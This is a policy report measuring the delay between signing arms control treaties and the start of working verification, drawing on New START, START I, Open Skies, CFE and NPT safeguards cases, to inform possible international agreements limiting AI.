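# How long arms control verification takes to start working after a deal is signed, and what that means for AI agreements

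## What counts as working verification and how the delay is measured

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, keep or test, and some provide for verification, which gives each party a way to check on the others. Verification has seldom been ready on the day of signature. Depending on the agreement, it has taken from under three weeks to several decades to begin, and under some agreements it never began. Rival governments that agreed to limit artificial intelligence (AI) during a crisis would face the same problem. How soon they could check on each other depends on what "check" means, because a government can photograph a rival's territory from orbit on the first day and still be years away from knowing whether the rival is cheating.

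*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification centre VERTIC, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties comply. Monitoring is only the gathering. A camera in a missile factory gathers information, but somebody still has to compare the footage with what the treaty permits and judge whether the party is complying. The handbook adds that where a breach would threaten national security, it has to be detected early enough for the other parties to respond. Later detection still has some use, but it would do little to reassure a government deciding whether to hold back its own programme.

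Verifiers have four basic tools: declarations, on-site inspections, remote sensors and national technical means. A declaration is a party's own list of the items, sites or activities that the agreement covers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how declarations work in nuclear non-proliferation. States report the amount and location of all the nuclear material on their territory, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out on-site inspections, in which inspectors visit the facilities, measure the material and check the layout of the buildings. The other two tools need no visit. Remote sensors include seismic stations that detect underground explosions from far away, and national technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems.

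Some treaties, such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, have relied on national technical means alone. According to Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, the United States and the Soviet Union had wanted a complete ban but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. A state that relies on its own satellites hardly has to wait, because they are already in orbit when negotiations begin, but it cannot check anything they don't show. Satellite images can show that a data centre is a large building with a large power supply, but not what its chips are computing. Proposals for checking AI therefore rely on inspections and on mechanisms built into the chips, many of them still at the pilot stage.

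### The milestones

Between the signing ceremony and a working system of checks lie several events that histories tend to run together:

- Signature: the governments' representatives sign the text. If there is no signature, the date of the political agreement takes its place.
- Entry into force: the treaty becomes legally binding, usually after enough signatories have ratified it, which means approving it under their own law.
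- First declaration: a party hands over its first list of what the agreement covers.
- First monitoring: inspectors make the first visit, or a sensor takes the first reading, under the agreement.
- Full coverage: the system monitors every site or region that the agreement covers, in the way its designers intended.
- First confident finding of compliance: a party or an inspectorate can say for the first time, on the evidence, that the other side is keeping the agreement.

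The verification lag is the time from signature to one of the later milestones, so a figure for it means little unless the milestone is stated. Under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, a network of some 300 sensor stations already monitors for explosions, as Baker notes. But the treaty has never entered into force, so its on-site inspections cannot begin. The lag to first monitoring ended long ago, while the lag to entry into force has reached thirty years and is still growing.

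Even a regime that starts smoothly can have smaller delays. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the parties began notifying each other of changes on the day it entered into force, 5 February 2011, but they had 45 days to exchange their first databases, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states renounced nuclear weapons, the legal obligation came before the inspection rules. Mayhew and colleagues write that the IAEA's board set up a committee to negotiate the contents of the inspection agreements only after the treaty entered into force in 1970.

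Specialists mix up the milestones too. Mayhew and colleagues say that SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty on missiles and bombers, entered into force in 1979, but a few lines later they say it was never ratified. The two governments signed the treaty in 1979, but it never entered into force.

The last milestone, confidence, is the hardest to put a date on because two governments can judge the same evidence differently. The other milestones can also be met without giving good grounds for confidence. For decades the IAEA's inspectors concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and Baker recounts that they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, though anyone judging by visits to declared sites would have concluded that verification was working.

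### Overlapping stages

Several of the jobs that lead to these milestones can happen at the same time, so adding up their durations overstates the delay. Suppose two governments sign an agreement to limit large AI training runs and must then do the work below. The durations are invented.

| Task | Can begin | Months needed | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification in both capitals | At signature | 8 | 8 |
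| First declarations | At entry into force | 2 | 10 |
| Agreeing the inspection rules | At signature | 5 | 5 |
| Recruiting and training inspectors | Once the rules exist | 6 | 11 |
| First round of inspections | Once declarations and inspectors are ready | 3 | 14 |
| Developing and building sensors | At signature | 14 | 14 |
| Installing sensors at every site | Once the sensors exist and the treaty is in force | 4 | 18 |
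| Judging the evidence | Once the inspections and the installation are complete | 3 | 21 |

The durations add up to 45 months, but the governments reach a confident finding in month 21 because some steps overlap. The first inspector enters a data centre in month 11, and full coverage comes in month 18. Each date depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, which project planners call the critical path. For the confident finding, that chain consists of 14 months to build the sensors, 4 to install them and 3 to assess the sensor data and the inspectors' findings.

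Speeding up a task that is off the critical path does not bring the first inspection forward. If both legislatures ratified in three months instead of eight, the declarations would arrive five months sooner, but the first inspection would still take place in month 11 because the inspectors would be in training until then. Agreeing the inspection rules in two months instead of five would bring the first inspection forward by only one month, to month 10, because the declarations would not arrive until then.

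Dependencies can also appear where the planners expected none. For example, legislators might refuse to vote until they see the inspection rules. Ratification would then end in month 13 and the first inspection would slip to month 15, even though no task took longer than planned.

Whether 21 months is tolerable depends on how fast the other side could do damage. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. With a 6-month cycle, three cycles would pass before either government could say with confidence that the other had complied, and the inspection rules written in month 5 might no longer fit the machines that need inspecting.

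### Preparation before signature

Now suppose that engineers had already worked on the sensors for twelve months when the crisis came and had two months of work left. Installation could then start as soon as the treaty entered into force in month 8 and would end in month 12. The inspectors would finish their first round in month 14, and the confident finding would come in month 17. The year of early work would shorten the lag by four months. If the governments had also settled the inspection rules and trained the inspectors in advance, the finding would come in month 16, and ratification would then be the step that limits the schedule.

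Preparation time needs its own count because the lag alone makes well-prepared regimes look faster than they were. New START's inspections and data exchanges drew on lessons from 15 years under its predecessor, START, according to a fact sheet that the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation (2010) issued on the day of signature. The test ban also took long preparation. Dahlman, who writes in *Verification* as a former chairman of its scientific expert group, took up that post in 1982, fourteen years before there was a treaty to sign. Baker finds the same pattern across the nuclear field, where each of the strongest verification systems succeeded a weaker one. A short lag in such cases is poor evidence of what governments could manage without earlier work to build on, which is roughly where an AI agreement would begin if the crisis came soon.

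Counting preparation as part of the lag would be no better. The signing has a known date, but preparation usually has no clear beginning, and much of it (seismology, satellite photography) went on for other reasons. Estimates of preparation time are therefore less certain than estimates of the lag, and a single total would hide which part was less certain.

Preparation can also go ahead when no treaty is under negotiation, as is now the case for nuclear disarmament. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026), from a disarmament conference in Uppsala, describes a 21-member UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament that should start work in January 2027. It also describes a private expert panel that started before the UN group. The panel's founders argue that negotiators will need ready-to-use tools when political momentum arrives.

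### What the existing data can measure

The obvious way to study the lag would be to measure it across a large set of agreements. The best candidate is *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. Its first version is dated June 2024 and its second June 2025, and the Centre's annual review for 2025 reports that just over 40 agreements were added that year. The database now holds 128 agreements, dating from 1817 to 2021. Linked tables cover the weapons and facilities each agreement regulates and its arrangements for consultation, self-reporting by the parties, and verification by others.

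Most of the published findings are first passes from a two-day research event in April 2026, where about 60 people worked through the data in teams. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the table on verification, which lists 99 mechanisms and records who inspects, how much access the inspectors get and what each check is for. They count 31 agreements with at least one mechanism, about a quarter of the total, while Leklem and Maheshwari count 33 from the same table. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. Agreements among many states use an international body about half the time.

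A larger group of agreements has no oversight. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sort the 128 agreements into four levels: independent verification, self-reporting that nobody checks, consultation, and no oversight. Nearly 40% fall into the last level, the largest of the four, and for these agreements the verification lag has no end point. Each agreement counts equally in that figure, whether it is a minor nineteenth-century pact or the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

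Tefera and colleagues also count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The zero may be partly a result of how they coded agreements. Baker's list of treaties that rely on IAEA inspection includes the Central Asian nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty, which five states signed at Semipalatinsk in 2006. Even with that treaty counted, the drop after the 1990s is steep.

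Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tried to measure how demanding each agreement's verification is. Their "verification intensity" score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight, at 2.0 each. Whether inspections start automatically, and how many phases of a weapon's life they cover, get 1.5 each. The inspectors' independence and the provisions on national technical means count for less. Here are some of the results:

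| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (US-Soviet, long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty (US-Soviet, intermediate-range missiles) | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than treaties on low-risk ones, though Miars and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the politics of each negotiation. Scores at the low end of the scale seem unreliable. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, yet it scores slightly higher than the Antarctic Treaty, which lets observers from its leading members go anywhere on the continent at any time. The team also chose the weights itself (an online tool lets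 users change them), and other teams at the event built different indexes from the same data.

The larger problem for this report is that intensity describes an agreement's text and doesn't measure how quickly verification starts. START I ranks highest in the table, but it was signed in 1991 and didn't enter into force until 1994. Chennery and colleagues mention a code for "initial" verification, which records whether an agreement provides for a first check of the declarations, but not when anyone carried it out.

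The Alva Myrdal Centre's public descriptions of its *AMC Data*, and the studies that use the data, don't give dates for when monitoring started. The centre's charts show when states signed, ratified or acceded, and how many years they took to commit once they could. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between signing and ratifying as a number of states, not a length of time.

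Other collections also stop at entry into force. According to its catalogue entry, Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* gives dates of signature and entry into force for every agreement proposed since 1945. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the same two dates in its yearbook and warns that many agreements bind a state only some time after it has ratified them.

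The dates of first inspections, first sensor readings and full coverage therefore have to come from the histories of individual treaties. Historians and former officials have described nuclear inspections most fully, so nuclear treaties are overrepresented among the cases with usable dates. Nobody can yet compute an average lag across the 128 agreements.

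## From signature to legal force

The right to inspect the other side under an arms control treaty normally begins when the treaty enters into force, not when it is signed. Entry into force follows ratification, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. If the treaty is between two governments, they then exchange documents called instruments of ratification. Under a treaty with many parties, each deposits its document with a government that keeps the official record. Until the last required document arrives, inspectors can train and plan their routes, but no country has to let them into its bases.

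### New START's 370 days

New START's timeline is easy to measure because the U.S. government published a date for almost every step. In the table below, the dates of signature, Senate consent and entry into force come from the U.S. Department of Defense. The date of the Russian vote comes from Pellerin's *New START Treaty to Take Effect Feb. 5* (2011), and the last two dates come from the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011).

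| Date | Step | Days after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2010 | Presidents Obama and Medvedev sign in Prague | 0 |
| 22 December 2010 | US Senate consents | 258 |
| 26 January 2011 | Russian parliament's upper chamber approves | 293 |
| 5 February 2011 | Entry into force | 303 |
| 22 March 2011 | Deadline for exchanging databases | 348 |
| 6 April 2011 | Inspections may begin | 363 |
| 13 April 2011 | First US inspection team arrives in Russia | 370 |

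Of the 370 days, 303 passed before the treaty had legal force and 67 after. The treaty's waiting period took up 60 of those 67 days, and the US team arrived a week after it ended.

Getting the treaty through the US Senate took most of the 303 days. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New START Overview* (2011), the Senate received the treaty about a month after the signing and approved it by 71 votes to 26. Brookings (2011) called the debate "surprisingly difficult". The 60-day wait for inspections could begin only when the treaty entered into force, so if both legislatures had voted three months sooner, inspectors could have arrived about three months sooner.

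The waiting period gave the parties time to prepare for inspections. According to Defence IQ's timeline, they had 5 days to name the types of aircraft that would carry inspectors and 25 days to exchange lists of inspectors and aircrew, who also needed visas. In late March they exchanged databases. Brookings reports that each side's was about 100 pages long and gave a location and a unique identifier for every missile, launcher and bomber. Before that exchange, inspectors would have had no declarations to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a waiting period.

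In March, before the first inspection, Russia exhibited its new RS-24 missile to a US team under the treaty, and the US Air Force showed a Russian team that its B-1B bomber was not equipped for nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense classes exhibitions as "inspection activities", and counting them as the first monitoring would take a few weeks off the 370 days. But a government has more time to prepare for an exhibition than for an inspection, which comes at short notice.

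Parts of the treaty had applied provisionally since the signing. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, prepared by the US government for the Senate and available from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, explains them clause by clause. The two governments agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites, set up a commission to handle disputes, and began sending nine kinds of notification, on matters such as missile launches and bomber exercises. Each also had to provide site diagrams of every facility open to inspection within 45 days of signature. That put the deadline in late May 2010, nearly eleven months before the first US team arrived in Russia. Regular data exchanges had to wait for entry into force, and inspections were not on the provisional list.

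Even this timetable depended on work inherited from START I. That treaty took nine years to negotiate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *START I Entry into Force* (1995), while formal talks on New START took about one year. The negotiators kept START I's combination of data exchanges, exhibitions, on-site inspections and satellite monitoring, and modelled the new commission closely on the old one. They also simplified the system by cutting each side's annual limit from 28 inspections to 18 and allowing more to be done on each visit. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes the new regime as less costly and complex. It was more demanding in one way, because inspectors could now count the warheads on a missile, where START I had assumed a fixed number for each type.

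Despite all this experience, inspections stopped between the two treaties. When START I expired on 5 December 2009, US monitors ended a 15-year mission at the Votkinsk missile plant, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I*. A Pentagon representative at the New START talks told Pellerin in early 2011 that neither country had hosted an inspection since then. The gap lasted 494 days, more than a year of which came after the presidents signed the new treaty. The two governments could have avoided the gap by extending START I for five years, as its text allowed, but they were already negotiating its replacement and let it expire.

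### The longer waits for START I and Open Skies

START I had taken much longer to enter into force. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991, and five months later the Soviet Union dissolved, leaving long-range nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, all four took the Soviet Union's place in the treaty, so it needed five ratifications instead of two. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to eliminate the weapons on their territory and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states.

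Russia ratified START I in November 1992 but refused to exchange ratification documents until Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus and Kazakhstan ratified START I as it stood. Ukraine's parliament argued over the nuclear weapons for more than two years, and Russia and the United States rejected its first, conditional ratification in November 1993. START I entered into force on 5 December 1994, once Ukraine had agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state.

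The governments began some verification work while waiting for START I to enter into force. On the day they signed the treaty, they also signed a separate agreement on the early exchange of inspector lists, which is mentioned in the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. Soon afterwards they exchanged data and inspected some missiles to check their technical characteristics. The treaty's commission held ten sessions before entry into force, partly to adapt a two-party treaty for five parties. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency recalled that Americans had also been running mock inspections, including at a submarine facility.

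Systematic inspections began on 1 March 1995, when three US teams arrived in Russia for the baseline round. Each side had 120 days to visit all of the other's declared facilities, of which the Federation of American Scientists counts 72 in the former Soviet Union and 35 in the United States. Inspectors had visited all of them by the end of June, less than seven months after the treaty entered into force but nearly four years after it was signed.

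The Treaty on Open Skies took longer. It lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, and 25 states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, according to the Government of Canada (2010). It needed 20 ratifications, including those of every state obliged to accept eight or more flights, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies*. This rule made sense for NATO members, which would have had little use for the treaty without flights over Russia, but it also let any one of those states delay the treaty for all the others.

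Most signatories of the Open Skies Treaty ratified it soon after signing, and the United States did so in 1993, but Russia and Belarus waited until 2001, according to a US government statement preserved by the Federation of American Scientists (2002). The treaty could not enter into force without them. Belarus deposited its ratification on 2 November 2001, and the treaty entered into force 60 days later, on 1 January 2002. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has an even stricter rule about which states must ratify, which has kept it from entering into force.

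Flights under the Open Skies Treaty did not begin as soon as it entered into force, because its members had to certify the aircraft first. The United States had its aircraft certified in May 2002. Russia made the first official flight, over the United Kingdom, on 8 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Flights Begin*.

| Treaty | Days from signature to legal force | Further days to first inspection or flight | Total |
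|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 303 | 67 | 370 |
| START I (baseline inspections) | 1,223 | 86 | 1,309 |
| Open Skies (official flights) | 3,570 | 219 | 3,789 |

In all three cases, the wait for legal force made up by far the larger part of the delay. The Open Skies total doesn't reflect the flights made before the treaty took effect. Canada flew a trial mission over Hungary in January 1990, before there was a treaty to sign, and the United States alone took part in 77 joint flights before entry into force. But those flights were voluntary, so a government with something to hide could have declined.

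Official sources give different dates for when Open Skies began to apply provisionally. The US statement dates provisional application of some elements from signature. The Government of Canada, one of the two governments that keep the treaty's official documents, gives 22 October 1993 in *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. The two dates may refer to different provisions.

### Starting without ratification

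Governments can apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as they did with parts of New START. A bolder example is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy equipment. The parties signed it on 19 November 1990 and at first applied only some of its provisions. After the Soviet breakup it had 29 parties, and all of them had to ratify it before it could enter into force.

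By June 1992 it was clear that Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan would miss the target date, a summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July. A history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website describes "near panic" among the diplomats, who feared losing momentum. The treaty had already survived several disputes, including one over Soviet transfers of equipment. The US ambassador, Lynn Hansen, proposed applying the whole treaty provisionally. US treaty lawyers rejected the idea, but Hansen won the argument, and the president and key senators approved. Within weeks all 29 states had agreed.

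Provisional application began on 17 July. A Canadian team arrived in Russia for the first inspection that day, and an American team followed a day later. According to another chapter of the history, also on the Federation of American Scientists' site, the Americans thought implementation should begin with notice of an inspection, while the Canadians thought it should begin with the inspectors' arrival. NATO members had scheduled 251 inspections for the first 120 days. A minister told Parliament that Britain carried out 21 inspections in that period and received seven (Hansard, 1992).

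The first inspection came 606 days after signature. The treaty entered into force definitively on 9 November, day 721, so provisional application brought inspections forward by 115 days. Provisional application came late, when 24 of the 29 states had already deposited their ratifications and the US Senate had long since approved the treaty. Russia was one of the five states that had not yet deposited, though it had ratified two days before the agreement in Helsinki. The case therefore doesn't show that governments would accept full inspections before their legislatures had voted. Under New START, where neither legislature had voted, the provisional terms excluded inspections.

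Provisional application was faster but less durable. The agreement, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992), was limited to 120 days. Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited their ratifications on 30 October, and the treaty entered into force ten days later, less than a week before the agreement would have expired. If they had deposited them a week later, the parties would have needed a new agreement to continue provisional application. Even when there is no time limit, the general law of treaties normally lets a state end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join the treaty.

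Governments can also skip ratification by making a political agreement, which is not legally binding. The same 29 states did this to limit the number of troops they kept in Europe. Each declared a national ceiling that the others could monitor and question. A state that exceeded its ceiling would face international censure but would not have broken a treaty. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was also a political agreement, designed to avoid a Senate vote.

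A leader can leave a political agreement as easily as a predecessor entered it, as the first Trump administration did with the Iran deal in 2018. Ratification offers only limited protection against withdrawal. The same administration withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019 and from Open Skies in November 2020, as the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) recounts. The Senate had approved both treaties. A ratified treaty does provide a withdrawal procedure, with a notice period in which the other parties can respond, which was six months for Open Skies.

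### What the 2026 ratification study found

The cases above suggest that the wait depends more on events and politics than on what a treaty says about inspections. Sánchez García and colleagues looked across the Alva Myrdal Centre's 128 agreements for a pattern in the ratification gap, meaning the states that have signed an agreement but not ratified it. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, has the largest gap in absolute numbers, with 33 states in the database (more recent UN records show 25). As a share of signatories, the gap is 28% for the treaty banning nuclear weapons and 27% for the Outer Space Treaty.

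The team tested whether badly designed agreements have larger gaps. They looked at whether the gap varied with the number of verification mechanisms (a proxy for how intrusive the checks are), the presence of procedures for compliance and disputes, and whether the agreement was between two states or among many. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was weak.

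This is some evidence that strict inspections don't put states off ratifying, but it is weak. A handful of agreements account for most of the gap, which leaves little variation for any design feature to explain. During negotiations, governments also tend to reject inspections they could never ratify, so the most objectionable designs may never appear in a database of signed agreements.

Comparing the number of states that signed a treaty with the number that ratified it also can't explain delay. START I has no gap between the two, yet it took more than three years to enter into force. Open Skies has a gap of one state, Kyrgyzstan, which signed but never ratified. START II has no gap either, since both countries ratified it, but it never entered into force.

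Sánchez García and colleagues found nothing in treaty design that explains the delay, and conclude that domestic politics is probably the main obstacle. They acknowledge that this conclusion comes from existing literature and individual cases, because a null result on design cannot show what does matter. Their American examples are the Senate's two-thirds rule, its 1999 rejection of the test ban, and President Trump's 2019 announcement that the United States would withdraw its signature from the Arms Trade Treaty. In China, they write, delay seems to come from strategic calculation and from bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies.

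The long debates over New START in the US Senate and over START I in the Ukrainian parliament both fit this explanation. Russia's refusal to bring START I into force until its neighbours joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits less well, because that was a dispute between governments. The team also warns that a long wait makes a change of government more likely. START I survived a change of US president and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but by then the United States and Russia both had strong reasons to want the weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under control.

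The team is cautious about applying its result to AI because companies, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules. It points out that Meta has withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of firms asked the EU in 2025 to delay its AI Act. Strict checks might therefore meet more resistance in an AI agreement than they did in arms control, though the team does not claim to have shown this.

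### How New START's inspections ended

A treaty can also stay in force after its inspections stop. The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic. President Biden agreed to a five-year extension two weeks after taking office in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but inspections did not resume. According to SpaceWar, Russia announced on 9 August 2022 that it would not admit US inspectors and accused the United States of obstructing Russian inspections.

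The United States tried to restart inspections in the second half of that year, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing US support for Ukraine. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped carrying out its verification provisions and attending the commission. The United States responded with countermeasures. From then on each side had to rely mainly on national technical means, which cannot count the warheads inside a missile.

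New START expired on 5 February 2026, exactly fifteen years after it entered into force. Inspectors had worked for about nine of those years. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but the United States did not respond to the offer and said it wanted a new treaty instead (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration set no timetable, and the three leaders announced no plans for arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

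## Agreeing inspection rules country by country

New START's inspectors had to wait for the treaty to enter into force, but the two governments had already agreed on the rules for their visits in a protocol signed with the treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protocol. Article III requires each party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It leaves the details to a separate agreement between that state and the IAEA. A country can therefore belong to the treaty for years before inspectors have the right to check its whole nuclear programme.

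The IAEA already had inspectors when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, so a lack of inspectors was not the problem. Governments approved the agency's Statute on 23 October 1956 and it entered into force on 29 July 1957, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Inspectors made their first visits in the early 1960s, under agreements that covered particular reactors or consignments of material, and by 1968 they had several years' practice at checking declarations against what was on site.

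### From treaty to first inspection

The committee that the IAEA's board set up after the treaty entered into force, in March 1970, finished a model safeguards agreement in 1971. Besides inspections and sampling, as Mayhew and colleagues note, the model provided explicitly for seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. A state that joins the treaty now normally goes through these steps:

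1. It joins the treaty and so promises to accept safeguards.
2. It negotiates its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, starting from the model text.
3. The IAEA's board approves the agreement, the two sides sign it, and the state completes whatever its own law requires for entry into force.
4. The state sends the IAEA an initial report, which is its opening declaration of all its nuclear material. The model text allows it 30 days from the end of the month in which the agreement entered into force.
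5. Inspectors make "ad hoc" inspections to check the initial report.
6. The state and the IAEA settle detailed arrangements for each facility, such as where inspectors may take measurements and how often they come. Routine inspections then follow those arrangements.

The facility arrangements can take a long time to negotiate, since plant operators worry about interruptions and commercial secrets. The model text sets a target of 90 days for them, but until they are agreed it lets inspectors make ad hoc inspections wherever the initial report indicates there is nuclear material. An AI agreement could likewise admit inspectors to data centres under general rules while engineers negotiated the specific ones.

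Most safeguards agreements stay close to the model, so governments have little to bargain over in the text. Even so, governments have taken very different lengths of time to get through the steps, as South Africa and North Korea show. The South African dates below come from *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). The North Korean dates come from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet On DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2003), the published *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992) and the agency's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993).

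| Step | South Africa | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the treaty | 10 July 1991 | 12 December 1985 |
| Signs its safeguards agreement | 16 September 1991 | 30 January 1992 |
| Agreement enters into force | 16 September 1991 | 10 April 1992 |
| First inspections under the agreement | November 1991 | May 1992 |

South Africa had its first inspection about four months after joining the treaty. North Korea's took nearly six and a half years, although both countries had the same model text and the same inspectorate. The two moved at similar speeds after signing their safeguards agreements, with the first inspection coming about two months later in South Africa and between three and four months later in North Korea. Measuring the verification lag from the signing of the safeguards agreement would therefore leave out more than six years of North Korea's delay.

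The six-year delay was mostly due to North Korea holding out for the removal of American nuclear weapons from South Korea, not to drafting. The United States removed the weapons in late 1991. In the meantime, the IAEA had some access under a 1977 agreement, which covered a research reactor and one other research facility but not the larger reactor whose fuel later caused the dispute.

### Missed deadlines

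The treaty's drafters had foreseen that states might stall, so Article III.4 set deadlines. The first parties had to open talks with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and states that joined later had to open them by the day they joined. Each safeguards agreement had to enter into force within 18 months of the start of talks, which for the first parties meant 1 March 1972 at the latest. Since the model agreement was not ready until 1971, the agency and dozens of governments had roughly a year to turn it into binding agreements.

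Some of the most industrialised countries took much longer. The non-nuclear members of Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy body, negotiated jointly with the IAEA and signed an agreement in 1973, which entered into force in 1977. Euratom had its own inspectors, so the negotiators had to settle how much of those inspectors' work the IAEA would rely on and how much it would repeat. West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries also put off ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1975. The treaty's deadline for agreeing inspection terms applies only to states that have joined, so these countries could settle the terms first.

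North Korea's agreement was due by June 1987 and came almost five years late, but the longest delays have been in countries with very little to inspect. Guinea-Bissau joined the treaty in 1976, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *States Parties*. The IAEA's board approved the country's safeguards agreement in 2012 and the government signed it in 2013, but it did not enter into force until 23 June 2022, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between Guinea-Bissau and the International Atomic Energy Agency*.

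Somalia took longer still. It ratified the treaty in 1970, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, so its agreement was due in 1972 under Article III.4. The IAEA's legal office lists the agreement as signed on 23 March 2026 and in force from 10 April 2026, 54 years late. Somalia would rank among the fastest states if the delay were measured from signature, because only 18 days passed between signature and entry into force.

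The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four non-nuclear states without a safeguards agreement in force at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan has not joined the treaty, so the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts three treaty members without agreements at 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia have since brought theirs into force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (June 2026). That appears to leave Equatorial Guinea as the only treaty member without an agreement in force, though the IAEA's board has already approved one.

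An agreement in force does not guarantee inspections either. States with little or no nuclear material can add a "small quantities protocol", and the original version suspended both the duty to send an initial report and the IAEA's right to verify anything. The IAEA's board revised the text in 2005, but the agency had to exchange letters with each state to apply the change. Twenty years later 13 states still had the old version, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them. Saudi Arabia gave up its old protocol only in the year to June 2025.

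Few other governments had reason to press Guinea-Bissau and Somalia, which have no enrichment or reprocessing plants, so their delays, the longest of all, deserve less weight. But Article III.4 sets no penalty for lateness, and North Korea also missed its deadline while a reactor there was producing plutonium.

### What the first inspections could establish

North Korea handed over its initial report on 4 May 1992, and inspectors arrived the same month. The report described the Radiochemical Laboratory, a nearly completed plant at Nyongbyon for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. North Korea said it had separated plutonium there only once, in 1990, using fuel from its 5-megawatt reactor. It presented the plutonium and the leftover waste to the inspectors, who sampled both.

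Inconsistencies between the samples and North Korea's declaration began to emerge in July 1992, three months after the agreement entered into force. The composition of plutonium depends on how long the fuel has spent in a reactor, and the plutonium that North Korea presented did not match the history it had declared for the fuel. The plutonium also didn't match the waste, as it should have if both came from a single round of processing. The agency concluded that it could not rule out that North Korea had more plutonium that it had not declared, in amounts anywhere from grams to kilograms, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb.

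To settle the question, the IAEA asked to see two sites at Nyongbyon that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. Officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and that the agency had relied on information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general formally requested a special inspection, the procedure for visits or places beyond those an agreement normally covers. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 12 March, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance, nine days before the agreement's first anniversary.

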